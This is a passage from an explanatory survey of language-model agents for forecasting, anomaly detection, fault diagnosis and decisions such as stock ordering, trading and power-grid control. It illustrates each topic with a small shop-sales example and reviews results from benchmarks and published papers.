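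Models newer than GPT-4o can make much better use of information about an event. Das and colleagues also used GIFT-CTX, a set of 245 forecasting tasks, each with a description of one shock or change. The score is the error as a share of the range of the actual values, with triple weight on the affected period. Chronos-2 scored 0.193 without the description. GPT-5.2 did worse with it, at 0.247, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.068 in the benchmark's own agent set-up, and Nexus reduced this to 0.052. Most of the improvement over Chronos-2 therefore came from giving the description to a strong model.

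### Is an agent worth it?

*Beyond Model-Centric Prediction* (2026), a position paper, makes the general case for agents. It argues that better models won't remove three limits of conventional forecasting, which is static, makes little use of outside tools and information, and has no explicit way to accumulate experience.

The Nexus results support the point about outside information. The evidence that experience helps is weaker, because CastFlow's memory of past cases reduced its squared error by 22% on river flow but by less than 1% on Belgian electricity prices. The system in *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026) also learns after deployment, using new outcomes to adjust how much it relies on each forecaster and how strongly it intervenes.

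However, much of this doesn't require a language model. An ordinary script can test ten forecasters on recent data every night and use the best one or take their median, so it also adapts in response to its errors. It costs little to run and always gives the same answer for the same data. Even *From Idea to Production* (Rosillo and Garza, 2026), in which TimeCopilot's makers announce a talk planned for December, lists the reliability of workflows driven by language models among the challenges.

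A language model is more likely to be worth its cost when useful information exists only as text, or when every series needs different preparation. The shop could start with the seasonal naive forecast and a foundation model, then use an agent only for weeks with a known event. It could keep the agent's adjustments only if they reduce the error over several such weeks. Financial forecasts need a further test, because a smaller price error doesn't guarantee a profitable trade.

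### Backtests

A *backtest* repeats the forecast at past dates, using only what was known at each date. For the shop, the agent can forecast week 2 from week 1, week 3 from weeks 1 and 2, and week 4 from weeks 1 to 3:

| Average error per day | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week | 0 | 20 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Average of the same weekday in all earlier weeks | 0 | 20 | 13.3 | 11.1 |

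Both methods miss the jump, but repeating last week recovers immediately. The backtest would have identified the better method for week 5 before that week began.

Nexus uses one group of backtests to refine the model's instructions, the most recent group to choose between versions, and a third to check the chosen version. Without this separation, an agent could keep changing its instructions until they fitted the past periods by luck.

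### Four routes of leakage

*Leakage* occurs when a forecaster has access to information that would not have been available at the time of the forecast. It makes a backtest look more accurate than later forecasts will be, and it can happen in at least four ways.

**A language model may remember what happened in the test period if its training data cover it.** Das and colleagues avoided Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 because the models' training data overlapped with the test period in LEAF. The same problem affects an agent's own backtests. If a model remembers the past periods, its forecasts for them will look too accurate, and a formula like the one in Nexus will give the model too much weight. Claude Opus 5.5 has training data up to June 2026, so by early October there were only about 14 weeks of later data to test it on.

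**News from after the forecast date.** An article from week 4 about a rival shop that closed in week 3 would reveal the jump to an agent forecasting from the end of week 2. A backtest should filter information by the date it became available, which may differ from the date it describes. Official statistics are often revised, and a backtest that uses Saturday's measured temperature to forecast Saturday's sales uses something nobody knew on Friday. Pan and colleagues therefore allow only weather and load forecasts issued on or before the forecast date. In backtests, Nexus also removes later entries from its profile of the series and withholds summaries written with the full history. An agent with access to files or the web might find the outcomes themselves.

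**Scaling on the whole series.** Many models need values between 0 and 1. In the shop series, the highest value is 160 in the first two weeks and 180 across all four. Dividing the first two weeks by 180 instead of 160 gives them a peak of 0.89 instead of 1. A forecaster could then use the fact that the scaled series reaches 1 to predict a higher peak later, so the scale has to come from data before the forecast date.

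**Choosing the method after seeing the outcome.** If a developer tries 20 equally good methods whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 10%, the best one will look about 19% better than average by chance, which is more than most of the gains reported above. Zhao and colleagues fixed the way TimeSeriesScientist combines its models before using the test data, and Das and colleagues report that they chose τ = 0.25 before measuring how other values performed.

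### Prediction intervals

The owner also needs to know how wrong the forecast might be, because running out of stock on Saturday may cost more than having a few items left over. A *prediction interval* gives a range and a probability, such as an 80% chance that Saturday's sales will be between 165 and 200. A forecaster's 80% intervals are *calibrated* if they contain the actual value about 80% of the time.

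One simple way to build an interval is to add past errors to the new forecast, but such an interval can allow for a jump only if the history already contains one. At the end of week 2, the errors from repeating last week had all been 0, so the shop's intervals for week 3 would have had no width, and all seven would have missed the actual values. At the end of week 4, a third of the errors were 20. An 80% interval that leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of the errors then runs from 120 to 140 for the next Monday, which includes the actual 122.

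The seven misses in week 3 also count as only one event, so checking calibration takes more data than it seems to. Even with 100 independent forecasts, the measured coverage of a perfectly calibrated 80% interval would typically differ from 80% by about 4 percentage points.

There is little evidence on agents' intervals. The main results for Nexus, CastFlow and TimeSeriesScientist report only the error of a single predicted value, although TimeSeriesScientist puts confidence intervals in its reports. Das and colleagues use "calibration" to mean tuning instructions and weights on past periods. Their formula implies a spread, but using that spread as an interval would be risky. In the festival example, the implied standard deviation is √(1/0.06), or about 4, although each of the three forecasts had a standard deviation of 10. Part of the reduction comes from the choice of τ, and part from treating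 the three forecasts' errors as independent.

TimeCopilot's leaderboard entry was scored on its whole forecast distribution, using the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). The score is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution and y is the outcome. Lower is better, and for a single predicted value the score equals the absolute error. If the shop sold 122 on Monday, a forecast of exactly 120 would score 2, while one that gave equal chances to 120 and 124 would score 1. CRPS measures accuracy and narrowness together, so a good score doesn't prove that the intervals are calibrated. The entry also used the fixed median rule, so its score can't show whether an agent's own intervals are reliable.

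Gruver and colleagues found signs that chat training made GPT-4's estimates of uncertainty less reliable, so a developer shouldn't simply ask the language model for a range. A time-series foundation model can supply an interval, but it applies only to that model's own forecast. If the agent then raises Saturday's forecast from 180 to 190, the range has to reflect the errors of the adjusted forecasts. Measuring those errors requires backtests of the complete agent, and each backtest requires another full run.

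## Detecting anomalies and finding their causes

An agent can also compare new data with a forecast. If the forecast range for Saturday was 165 to 200 and the shop sold 90, something unusual probably happened. Anomaly detection finds such values, and *diagnosis* identifies the kind of change and, if possible, its cause. Both depend on what the agent treats as normal.

### What counts as normal

The shop averages 127.1 sales a day over all 28 days, with a standard deviation of 24.6. By that measure, the most unusual days are the two Saturdays with 180 sales, 2.1 standard deviations above the average. The first Monday of the level shift looks ordinary at 120 sales, although that is 20 more than the Monday before.

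| Normal means | Saturday, week 3 (180) | Monday, week 3 (120) | Monday, week 4 (120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all 28 days | 52.9 above | 7.1 below | 7.1 below |
| The same weekday last week | 20 above | 20 above | No difference |
| The same weekday in weeks 1 and 2 | 20 above | 20 above | 20 above |

After a lasting change in level, a detector that compares each day with one week earlier raises alarms for seven days and then stops, while one that always compares with weeks 1 and 2 keeps raising them.

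Telling what is normal sometimes requires knowledge of the system. *Argos* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run on 256 graphics processors that hung at 17:20. The processors still reported full utilization, which looks healthy, and engineers didn't stop the run until 17:50. The hang was visible in the readings, which vary during a working run but had become constant.

A detector's score also depends on how correct and false detections are counted. In an example from the same paper, ten readings contain two incidents, at readings 2–3 and 5–8, and the detector flags readings 1–2 and 8–10. Its F1 score is 0.36 if every reading is counted separately, and 0.80 if flagging one reading in an incident counts as detecting all of that incident's readings. If each incident counts once but every falsely flagged reading counts as an error, the score is 0.57. If falsely flagged readings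 are ignored, the score is 1.

### Rules that correct an existing detector

Argos, which Gu and colleagues developed mainly at Microsoft, uses a language model to write detection rules as Python code. The rules run without the model after deployment, so the same data always produce the same alarms. SigLLM instead uses a language model to find anomalies directly. When Gu and colleagues ran it ten times on one series, no two runs gave the same results.

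Argos builds its rules around the mistakes of a detector that is already in use:

1. It runs the existing detector on labelled past data and collects the anomalies it missed and its false alarms.
2. GPT-4o writes one set of rules to catch the missed anomalies and another to recognize the false alarms.
3. Further agents repair code that doesn't run and revise any rule that scores worse than its previous version on separate validation data.
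4. In use, the rules for missed anomalies can only add alarms to the detector's output, and the rules for false alarms can only cancel them.

One rule from the paper flags any reading more than 20% away from the average of the last N readings, and any stretch whose average differs by more than 20% from that of a longer stretch. It worked well on the server data it was written for. On the shop series, with N = 7, it would raise an alarm every Saturday from week 2 and miss the jump, which raised average sales by only 17%. But a person reading the rule could see why it fails and fix it, which is much harder with a neural network.

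The table gives F1 scores, counting each incident once and every false reading.

| Data | Best existing detector | Argos rules alone | Rules and detector merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPI (internet companies) | 0.819 | 0.890 | 0.897 |
| Yahoo (real and synthetic) | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.810 |
| Microsoft (AI training hardware) | 0.724 | 0.936 | 0.929 |

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Gu and colleagues report the best of five attempts for Argos but chose the settings of the competing neural networks on training data.

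Merging hardly changed the averages, but it prevented some bad failures. The rules alone did worse than the existing detector on five of the series or groups of series, in one case scoring 0.67 against 0.99, while the merged version didn't do worse on any. Gu and colleagues showed this only on their test data, although they call it an accuracy guarantee. A new kind of reading could still trigger a bad rule.

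Testing the rules mattered much more than writing them. On the KPI data, rules that GPT-4o wrote without feedback averaged an F1 of only 0.129. Fifty rounds of writing and testing cost less than $10.

### Specialized analysers

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert*, use a language model in the detector itself. Their system, SAGE, runs four analysers, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on each window of 400 readings. One looks for isolated spikes and drops, one for lasting changes in trend, average or variance, one for changes in the seasonal cycle, and one for changes in the shape of a repeating pattern. Each has its own statistical tools and charts. The tools receive the exact values, and the model receives a short summary.

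Another agent, the Detector, compares the findings, scores the evidence for each suspected anomaly from 0 to 100, and discards any anomaly that scores below 50. One strong finding can outweigh several weak ones because the analysers don't vote. To help with the comparison, the Detector also sees normal stretches of the same series with artificial anomalies added. A final agent writes the report, with instructions not to add causes that the evidence doesn't support.

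On the shop series, the first analyser's standard thresholds would flag nothing, because no day is three standard deviations from the average. The analyser for lasting changes could find the jump once it had removed the weekly pattern. What the Detector would do next is less clear, because it is instructed to mark the whole region after a lasting change, which would be half the series, but also to expect fewer than 5% of readings to be anomalous.

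When each reading was scored separately, SAGE had an average F1 of 66.3% on three collections of web and server data. A much simpler method, which removes the trend and seasonal pattern and flags large remainders, scored 53.2%. That was higher than the best neural network (46.1%) and LLMAD, another system based on a language model (46.0%). SAGE led the simpler method by 26 points on the KPI data but by only 6 to 8 points on the other two collections. SAGE's 61.0% on the KPI data can't be compared with the 0.897 for Argos because the scoring and the test portions differ.

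SAGE's score on the Yahoo data fell from 79.7% to 34.8% without its numerical tools and to 41.1% without separate specialists. Specialization made less difference on the other two collections. Removing parts also changed how much computation the system used, so these tests don't show that four agents are better than one using the same amount.

Detecting an anomaly was often easier than identifying its type. In a test with artificial anomalies, the pattern analyser located 97% of the changes in shape, but SAGE identified the type correctly in only 31% of the detected cases. For lasting changes, the detection rate was 82%, and SAGE identified the type correctly in 93% of the detected cases.

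SAGE is also slow. It took about 80 seconds to process a window with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it has to wait for the window to fill first. At one reading a minute, filling a window takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, so an alarm could arrive long after the fault. Kang and colleagues suggest using a lightweight detector to pick out suspicious windows for SAGE to examine, but they haven't tested how many anomalies the detector would miss.

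### When a fault becomes the new normal

A detector has to adapt to lasting changes. Otherwise, the shop's detector would raise alarms every day from week 3 onwards. But if it adapts to all the data it receives, it will also adapt to faults. Chen and colleagues call this the main risk in monitoring a continuous stream, because the detector can start to treat a short-lived anomaly as normal.

*CALM* (Devireddy and Huang, 2025) uses a language model to decide which changes the detector should learn. The foundation model TimesFM forecasts the series, and the system flags readings that fall far outside the forecast range. Gemini 1.5 Flash receives each flagged reading with the data before and after it. If too little data has arrived since the reading, the system waits. Gemini labels a lasting change "keep" and a passing one "remove". The system replaces removed readings with the forecast and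 retrains TimesFM on the ones it keeps.

Devireddy and Huang measured how well the detector ranked anomalous readings above normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They report that retraining helped on most of their datasets, with a largest gain of 0.351 and a largest loss of 0.232. They attribute many of the losses to retraining models that were already very good, but only two of the ten datasets with the largest losses had a starting score above 0.61. They also didn't test retraining without the language model, so it's unclear from their results whether its judgements helped.

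The larger problem is that a lasting change can still be a fault. In the paper's example, a server's processor use jumps from about 30% to 95% and then settles near 60%. The model correctly identifies a new stable state and outputs "keep", but a runaway program could produce the same readings, and after retraining the detector would treat them as healthy.

Suppose the shop's till began counting some sales twice in week 3. A retrained detector would treat the inflated figures as normal and, once the till was fixed, report the correct figures as a sudden drop. A safer system would wait to retrain until a person had confirmed the cause. It could also keep the old detector running alongside the new one, so that a gradual or lasting fault would still show up against the earlier data.

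### A test in which the cause is known

Diagnosis is hard to test on real data because people often disagree about the cause or never find it. *TraceBench*, from August 2026, avoids this problem by simulating three simple mechanical systems: a bouncing ball, a mass that moves between two walls, and a block on a slope. In each simulation, either nothing changes or one parameter jumps to a new value at an unknown moment. For the ball, the parameter could be gravity, air drag, the ball's mass or its bounciness. The agent gets noisy recordings of quantities such as position and speed, and has to name the parameter that changed or answer that none did.

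Some of these cases would be impossible to solve, for three reasons that also apply outside physics:

- The change has no visible effect, for example if the ball becomes bouncier after its last bounce.
- The new value could have been there from the start. If the bounciness changes before the first bounce, no recorded bounce shows the old value.
- Another cause would look the same. Once the ball is at rest, the force on the ground depends only on mass times gravity, so the data can't show which of them changed.

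The benchmark filters out the first two kinds by comparing each case with two more simulations, one with no change and one with the new value throughout. It keeps a case only if the case differs from both simulations by more than twice the expected noise in at least one recorded quantity. Hand-written rules filter out the third kind. Real incidents aren't filtered this way, so the scores probably overstate how well the agents would diagnose them.

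The tests varied the amount of noise, whether the agent got a description of the system, whether it got three labelled examples of each possible answer, and whether it answered directly for ten recordings or wrote a reusable Python script to classify them. The main tests included both the description and the examples. Each of the agents' scores below on visible recordings comes from 150 recordings, and guessing would score 18.9%.

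| Agent | Low noise, direct | Low noise, script | Low noise, script on new recordings | High noise, direct | High noise, script | High noise, script on new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 93.3% | 85.3% | 67.1% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 85.3% | 68.7% | 61.4% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 76.0% | 73.3% | 60.4% | 56.0% | 54.7% | 44.0% |
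| MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenCode | 29.3% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 30.0% | 35.3% | 29.9% |

Each model ran in a different agent program, so the program may explain some of the differences. Trained on the same labelled examples, the best conventional classifier without extra information got 30.0% right at low noise and 28.0% at high noise, about the same as MiniMax-M2.7. GPT-5.5 was cheap for its accuracy. It cost $1.30 to $1.80 per batch of ten recordings, compared with $5.20 to $8.60 for Claude Opus 4.6.

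Quadrupling the noise lowered the three stronger agents' direct-answer accuracy by an average of 18.7 points. Removing the description lowered accuracy even more. At high noise, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.3% and Gemini's from 56.0% to 31.3%. The test without the description also hid the names of the measurements and possible answers, so the agents couldn't use what they knew about physics.

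The labelled examples didn't clearly help. Without them, the scores for direct answers rose to 88.7% for GPT-5.5 and 64.7% for Gemini, but differences of this size could easily be chance. Removing the examples reduced token use by 18% for GPT-5.5 and 34% for Gemini. It therefore makes sense for a developer with limited time to describe the system and its measurements before collecting labelled faults.

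The agents rarely looked at charts. Gemini drew between two and five per batch on average and opened none of them. GPT-5.5 opened fewer than one per batch. The three stronger agents relied instead on printed numbers, reading about 4,600 per batch. No test required them to look at a chart, so it isn't clear whether doing so would have helped.

At low noise, the same three agents' scripts were on average 9.1 points less accurate than their direct answers. At high noise the gap was 3.8 points, too small to rule out chance. The scripts also did worse on new recordings than on the ten the agents had seen, probably because the agents had fitted their thresholds to those ten. This matters for a system like Argos, which depends on reusable code, though Argos had far more labelled data to test its rules on, which may be why they worked better on new data. A developer who needs the same answer every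 time can use a script, but should test it on recordings the agent has not seen.

### Software and industrial systems

Real incidents come with far more data and no short list of possible answers. In OpenRCA, a benchmark of software failures, an agent must find the root cause from tens of gigabytes of measurements, log files and records of requests. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models solve well under half of OpenRCA's cases. An agent can also be right by luck if it names a component that is often faulty. *DataTrace* reports that in OpenRCA 2.0, which checks the steps between cause and failure, many correct answers had no proper support in the evidence.

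*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that the agent supplied with OpenRCA often leaves some of the files unopened and tends to blame the first anomaly it finds. More specialized agents may not do better. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) claims in its full title that simple set-ups diagnose failures better than hand-crafted agents. It also cites a report by Artificial Analysis and IBM whose title says that frontier models score below 50% on ITBench-AA, a test of business IT tasks.

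AIOpsLab and AssetOpsBench test a wider range of work. AIOpsLab puts the agent in a live cloud system and deliberately introduces faults, so the tester knows the cause, as in *TraceBench*. The agent can investigate the system while it runs, instead of only reading a recording. AssetOpsBench covers monitoring and maintaining industrial equipment. There don't seem to be published scores for the newest models on either benchmark, and any overall score would mix diagnosis with other skills.

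GPT-5.5's score of 93.3% across three simple simulated systems is a poor guide to its performance in a data centre. *TraceBench* gives the agent a list of every candidate cause and specifies that at most one thing changed. In a real incident, several things may change at once, and the true cause may not be in the data.

### Why a correlated signal is not yet a cause

Suppose the shop put up a new window display on the Monday of week 3, and a rival shop closed the same day. If an agent records each event as 0 before that day and 1 after it, both have a correlation of 0.41 with daily sales. No analysis of these 28 days can separate their effects, because the two records are identical. This is the third kind of unsolvable case in *TraceBench*.

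A park that is busy only at weekends would have a correlation of 0.84 with sales, because sales are also higher at weekends. An agent that ranked possible causes by correlation would wrongly blame the park for the jump, since the park was just as busy in week 2. Comparing each day with the same weekday a week earlier would rule out the park but leave the display and the rival tied.

Correlated signals are especially common in software. As *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) points out, one failure can spread through many components, and each of them may then show an anomaly. If a slow database slows down a website, measurements of both change, and so does the number of complaints. The order of events helps identify the cause only if the clocks agree and the readings are frequent enough. Daily totals can't show which of two events on the same day came first.

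In the SAGE paper, Kang and colleagues use "diagnosis" to mean describing the abnormal behaviour and the evidence for it. They state that a single series can show a level shift without identifying the outside event that caused it. To support a causal claim, an agent needs evidence of what would have happened without the suspected cause.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the suspected cause and nothing else. To test whether a display raises sales, for example, a shop owner could pick three of the next six weeks at random and put up the display only in those weeks. There are 20 ways to choose three weeks out of six, so if the display had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that those three weeks had the three highest sales totals. That chance is the same even if sales are rising for some other reason, because the weeks are chosen at random.

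When an experiment isn't possible, comparing the shop with a similar one can help. If a similar shop across town, with no new display and no rival nearby, gained 15 sales a day from the same Monday, the display and the rival together probably account for only about 5 of the 20. This assumes that without the display and the rival, both shops' sales would have changed by the same amount, which the agent can partly check by comparing their earlier sales.

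The agent can also look for an effect that only one of the causes would have. If the rival's closure explains the jump, many of the new customers should live near the rival. Similarly, a bouncier ball rebounds faster from each impact, while a change in gravity also alters its flight between bounces. The description probably helped the agents in *TraceBench* so much because it let them work out such differences.

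Another way to test a suspected cause is to reverse it, although on a live system this is also a repair and needs its own safeguards. If sales fall by 20 when the display comes down and rise again when it goes back up, coincidence is much less likely. A single recovery is weaker evidence. For example, restarting a server can clear the symptoms of a memory leak without showing which program caused it.

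Until it has such evidence, the shop's agent should report that sales rose by 20 a day from the Monday of week 3 and that the display and the rival's closure both fit the timing. It should add that testing the display in randomly chosen weeks would show whether the display affects sales.

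## Turning the analysis into decisions and actions

The owner still has to order stock for week 5, whatever the agent has found out about week 3. An order, a trade or a change to a traffic signal differs from an answer because the agent can choose only from the actions that exist and must respect hard limits, such as the size of the stockroom. Some errors also do more harm than others, and the action can change the data that the agent sees next. Chen and colleagues' definition of decision support includes a predefined set of actions and respect for the field's constraints.

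### Ordering stock for week 5

Suppose customers will want 974 items in week 5, which is 2 a day more than in week 4. Each lost sale costs the shop $5, and each unsold item costs $1.

| Order | Where the number comes from | Difference from demand | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 890 | Average of the last four weeks | 84 too few | $420 |
| 960 | Last week's total | 14 too few | $70 |
| 1,000 | Last week's total plus a margin | 26 too many | $26 |
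| 1,091 | Straight line through the 28 days | 117 too many | $117 |

Last week's total is the most accurate forecast, but ordering 1,000 costs less than half as much. The straight line is the least accurate forecast, but it gives a much cheaper order than the four-week average because it errs in the direction that costs less.

The owner doesn't know the demand, so the order has to depend on how likely each level of demand is. Adding one item to an order of Q saves $5 if demand turns out to be above Q and wastes $1 if it doesn't. The extra item is worth ordering as long as 5 × P(demand > Q) is greater than 1 × P(demand ≤ Q), which holds until P(demand ≤ Q) reaches 5/6. The best order is therefore the level that demand has an 83% chance of not exceeding. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 960 and standard deviation 40, that level is about 999.

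With this forecast, ordering 960 would be cheaper than ordering 1,000 in 57% of weeks, because 1,000 is cheaper only when demand is at least 967. But 960 costs $96 a week on average and 1,000 costs $60, since the larger order avoids the most expensive weeks. An owner who compared the two orders over a week or two could easily pick the wrong one. The agent mainly contributes a good forecast range and a sensible estimate of the two costs, which an ordinary formula can use to calculate the order size.

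The ideal order may not be allowed. If the supplier sells only boxes of 50 and the stockroom holds 1,000 items, the agent can order 950 or 1,000, but not 960 or 1,091. The ordering software should reject orders that break these limits, because the model may not follow them even if they are in the prompt.

The order also affects the data. If the shop orders 890 items and sells out, its records will show sales of 890 even though demand was 974, and a forecast of 890 will look perfect. If the agent then orders whatever sold the week before, its orders can never rise, because the shop can't sell more than it stocks, and any quiet week will lower them permanently. To prevent this, the shop should record when it runs out, and the agent should treat sales in those weeks as a minimum for demand.

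### Trading

A small investor's trades barely affect prices, so researchers can test a trading agent by replaying past market data. In *StockBench*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave 13 language models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade 20 large American stocks over 82 trading days, from 3 March to 30 June 2025. They chose dates after the models' knowledge cutoffs to avoid leakage. Each morning, the agent received prices, its own recent actions and up to five recent news articles per stock, and could request company figures such as the price-to-earnings ratio. It then increased, reduced or held its position in each stock. If it tried to spend more than its available cash, it had to revise the order.

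The baseline was buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks on the first day and holding them. The table shows average results over three runs for some of the models.

| Strategy | Return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.9% | 11.8% |
| **Buy and hold** | **0.4%** | **15.2%** |
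| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 13.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.9% | 14.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2.8% | 14.4% |

Eight of the 13 models earned more than buy and hold, and the largest drop in portfolio value was smaller for all 13. These results don't match the paper's abstract, which says that most models struggle to beat buy and hold.

The smaller falls don't necessarily show skill. The agents started with all their money in cash, and keeping a tenth of it uninvested would have reduced a 15.2% fall to about 13.7%. In a separate test, every agent did worse than buy and hold from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and better from May to August, when it rose. The agents' rankings also changed between the two periods, and gpt-oss-120b went from last to first.

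Some of the variation comes from the models themselves. Across three runs, gpt-oss-120b's returns had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, and the paper gives their average as −0.9%, −0.4% and −1.2% in three places for what seems to be the same set-up. Kimi-K2's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4% without news, and to 0.6% without news or company figures. Chen, Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents use both kinds of information well, but Kimi-K2's return varied by 1.7 points between runs with the full data, which is more than either drop.

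Luck in the market is harder to measure, because all three runs of each model covered the same 82 days. Suppose an agent with no skill holds a different mix of stocks from the buy-and-hold portfolio, and the gap between their yearly returns has a standard deviation of 6 points. Over 82 trading days, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points, more than the best model's lead of 2.1. A steady lead of 2.1 points would have to continue for about 11 such periods, or three and a half years, to reach two standard errors, and the model would be long out of date by then.

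Chen, Yao and colleagues also left out trading costs. If an agent traded a quarter of its portfolio's value every day and paid 0.1% on each trade, it would lose about 2% of its money over the test, which is almost all of the best model's lead.

### Live trials

A model trading live can't have memorized the outcomes, but luck can still affect its results. In late 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, in which six models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies for two weeks. Qwen3-Max gained 22.32%, DeepSeek V3.1 gained 4.89%, and the other four lost money, according to *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* (Malik, 2025). Reports of the losers' balances differ, but those in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* imply that each lost 42% to 59% and that the six models' combined money fell from $60,000 to about $42,300.

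Losses this large in two weeks suggest that the models took enormous risks, so the winner may simply have been lucky. If six traders with no skill had returns averaging zero with a standard deviation of 20%, the best of them would gain about 25% on average.

The next contest, which lasted two weeks and had ended by 5 December 2025, had a different winner. ForkLog reports that Grok 4.20 gained an average of 12% and made a profit in all four competitions, and that GPT-5.1 came second. Earlier versions of Grok and GPT-5 had taken the last two places in the first contest. The four competitions ran at the same time, so they are much weaker evidence than four competitions held in different fortnights would be.

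HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a live foreign exchange trial in which reported results ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek. Models that traded more often or took more risk didn't reliably earn more. Qwen had also won an earlier cryptocurrency contest, in which DeepSeek came second. Qwen's two wins may be due to chance, since if the same six equally good models entered two contests, one of them would win both one time in six.

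Longer trials have the same limitation. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) covered 50 days and found that success in one market didn't carry over to another, and that scores on general benchmarks didn't predict trading results. The platform in *When Agents Trade* (2025) had been trading for two months when the paper appeared, probably in some of the same weeks. Together, these trials cover only a few short stretches of the market, and their models are well behind those of late 2026. The trials don't show that any model can reliably beat a buy-and-hold strategy after costs.

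### Power grids

In a power grid, an action changes voltages and flows across the network, so replaying old measurements can't show what a different action would have done, and an agent needs a model of the grid to test its plan. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can open or close certain switches, install and run a limited number of batteries, or cut the power supplied to certain customers by up to a set fraction. The prompt gives switches priority over batteries and allows cutting customers' power only as a last resort.

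Engineers express the voltage at each connection point, or *bus*, as a fraction of its intended value. To see how a proposal moves through the system, suppose the limits are 0.95 and 1.05 and the voltage at one bus is 0.93.

1. A program analyses the network and lists the low voltage as a violation. It would also list overloaded lines and buses cut off from the grid.
2. The language model receives the list, a description of the network and the permitted actions. It proposes closing a switch so that power can reach the bus by a second route.
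3. The system closes the switch in a copy of the network and runs a *power-flow calculation*, which solves the physical equations for the voltages and flows. The voltage rises to 0.96, but a line now carries 104% of its rated load.
4. The system rejects the plan because it has replaced one violation with another. It restores the copy and asks for a new plan.
5. The model proposes a battery that supplies 3 megawatts of active power, which does useful work, and 4 megavars of reactive power, which supports the voltage. The battery is rated at 5 megavolt-amperes, and 3² + 4² = 5², so it can just do this. The new calculation shows no violations, and the system accepts the plan.

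A similar system, in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), simulated the loss of a line and found that the voltage was too high at two buses. It lowered the output settings of some generators, ran the calculation again and found no violations.

Zhang and colleagues tested Grid-Agent on standard simulated networks with up to 69 buses and 29 violations at once. With GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cleared every violation in every scenario. The success rate was 63% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 44% with GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 nano almost never cut customers' power, even when that may have been the only solution. Grid-Agent can therefore use the calculations to reject bad plans, but a weak model may still fail to find a good one.

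Zhang and colleagues claim that Grid-Agent does better than traditional methods, but their results only compare language models with one another. They leave to future work a comparison with *optimal power flow*, the standard way of calculating the cheapest safe settings for a grid. Until someone makes that comparison, it's unclear what the language model adds when the violations and permitted actions are already in numerical form.

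### What a solver can certify

A power-flow calculation can confirm that a plan is *feasible* under its model, meaning that the planned state satisfies the equations and stays within the limits given to the program. An optimiser may also show that no small change would make the plan cheaper. Neither can confirm that the model's data match the real grid.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an agent that calls solvers for every number it reports. In one run on a standard 118-bus network, the solver converged and the checks found no voltage or line violations. But the generators supplied only 3,868 of the 4,242 megawatts needed, a gap of about 374 megawatts, or 9% of demand. In a real grid, generation has to cover demand plus losses. The agent reported the gap and suggested that the program had either scaled demand differently in two places or left some customers without power in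 its solution. An agent that checked only for convergence and violations would have missed the gap.

The limits can also differ. The highest voltage in that run was 1.06, exactly the upper limit in the network's data. The same voltage would violate the smart-grid system's limit of 1.05. The busiest line carried only 3.97% of its rated load, but the paper reports loads of 137% or more in its line-failure tests on the same network. The two analyses may have used different settings, but no solver can determine which ratings belong to the real lines.

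A solver makes each calculation repeatable, but the language model still chooses which calculations to run, so agents with identical solvers can produce different results. Jin and colleagues had six language models look for the five most critical lines in the 118-bus network. Five models gave the same list and a maximum overload of 137%, while GPT-5 mini gave a slightly different list and a maximum overload of 165%.

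A solver also can't check whether its objective is suitable. Given a forecast of exactly 890 for week 5, it will correctly calculate that ordering 890 items costs the least. If customers who find the shelves empty never return, a lost sale may really cost $50, and a solver that uses a lower figure will recommend too small an order even with a perfect forecast range. In Grid-Agent, a plan that cuts power to a hospital could pass the final check unless someone has removed the hospital from the list of customers whose supply the agent may reduce.

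The people who set up the solver therefore have to check its inputs, limits and costs separately. Comparing total supply with total demand would have caught the gap in the GridMind run. The data also have to be recent. Grid-Agent took more than 16 seconds on average with its larger models. A real grid could change in that time, so the system should measure it again just before acting.

### Traffic signals

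Traffic signals give an agent few choices, which makes them safer to automate. *LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lets a language model choose among four settings at each junction. Each setting lets traffic either go straight on or turn left, from either the north and south or the east and west. The movements in each setting don't cross, so even a poor choice can't give two crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time. Every change of setting includes three seconds of yellow and two seconds of red in all directions.

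At each change, the model receives the number of queued and approaching cars in every lane, along with advice to prioritize long queues. It writes out its reasoning and picks a setting for the next 30 seconds. Lai and colleagues tested this in a traffic simulator with data from two Chinese cities, Jinan and Hangzhou. The table gives average journey times in seconds.

| Controller | Jinan 1 | Jinan 2 | Jinan 3 | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 |
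|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 482 | 441 | 450 | 616 | 487 |
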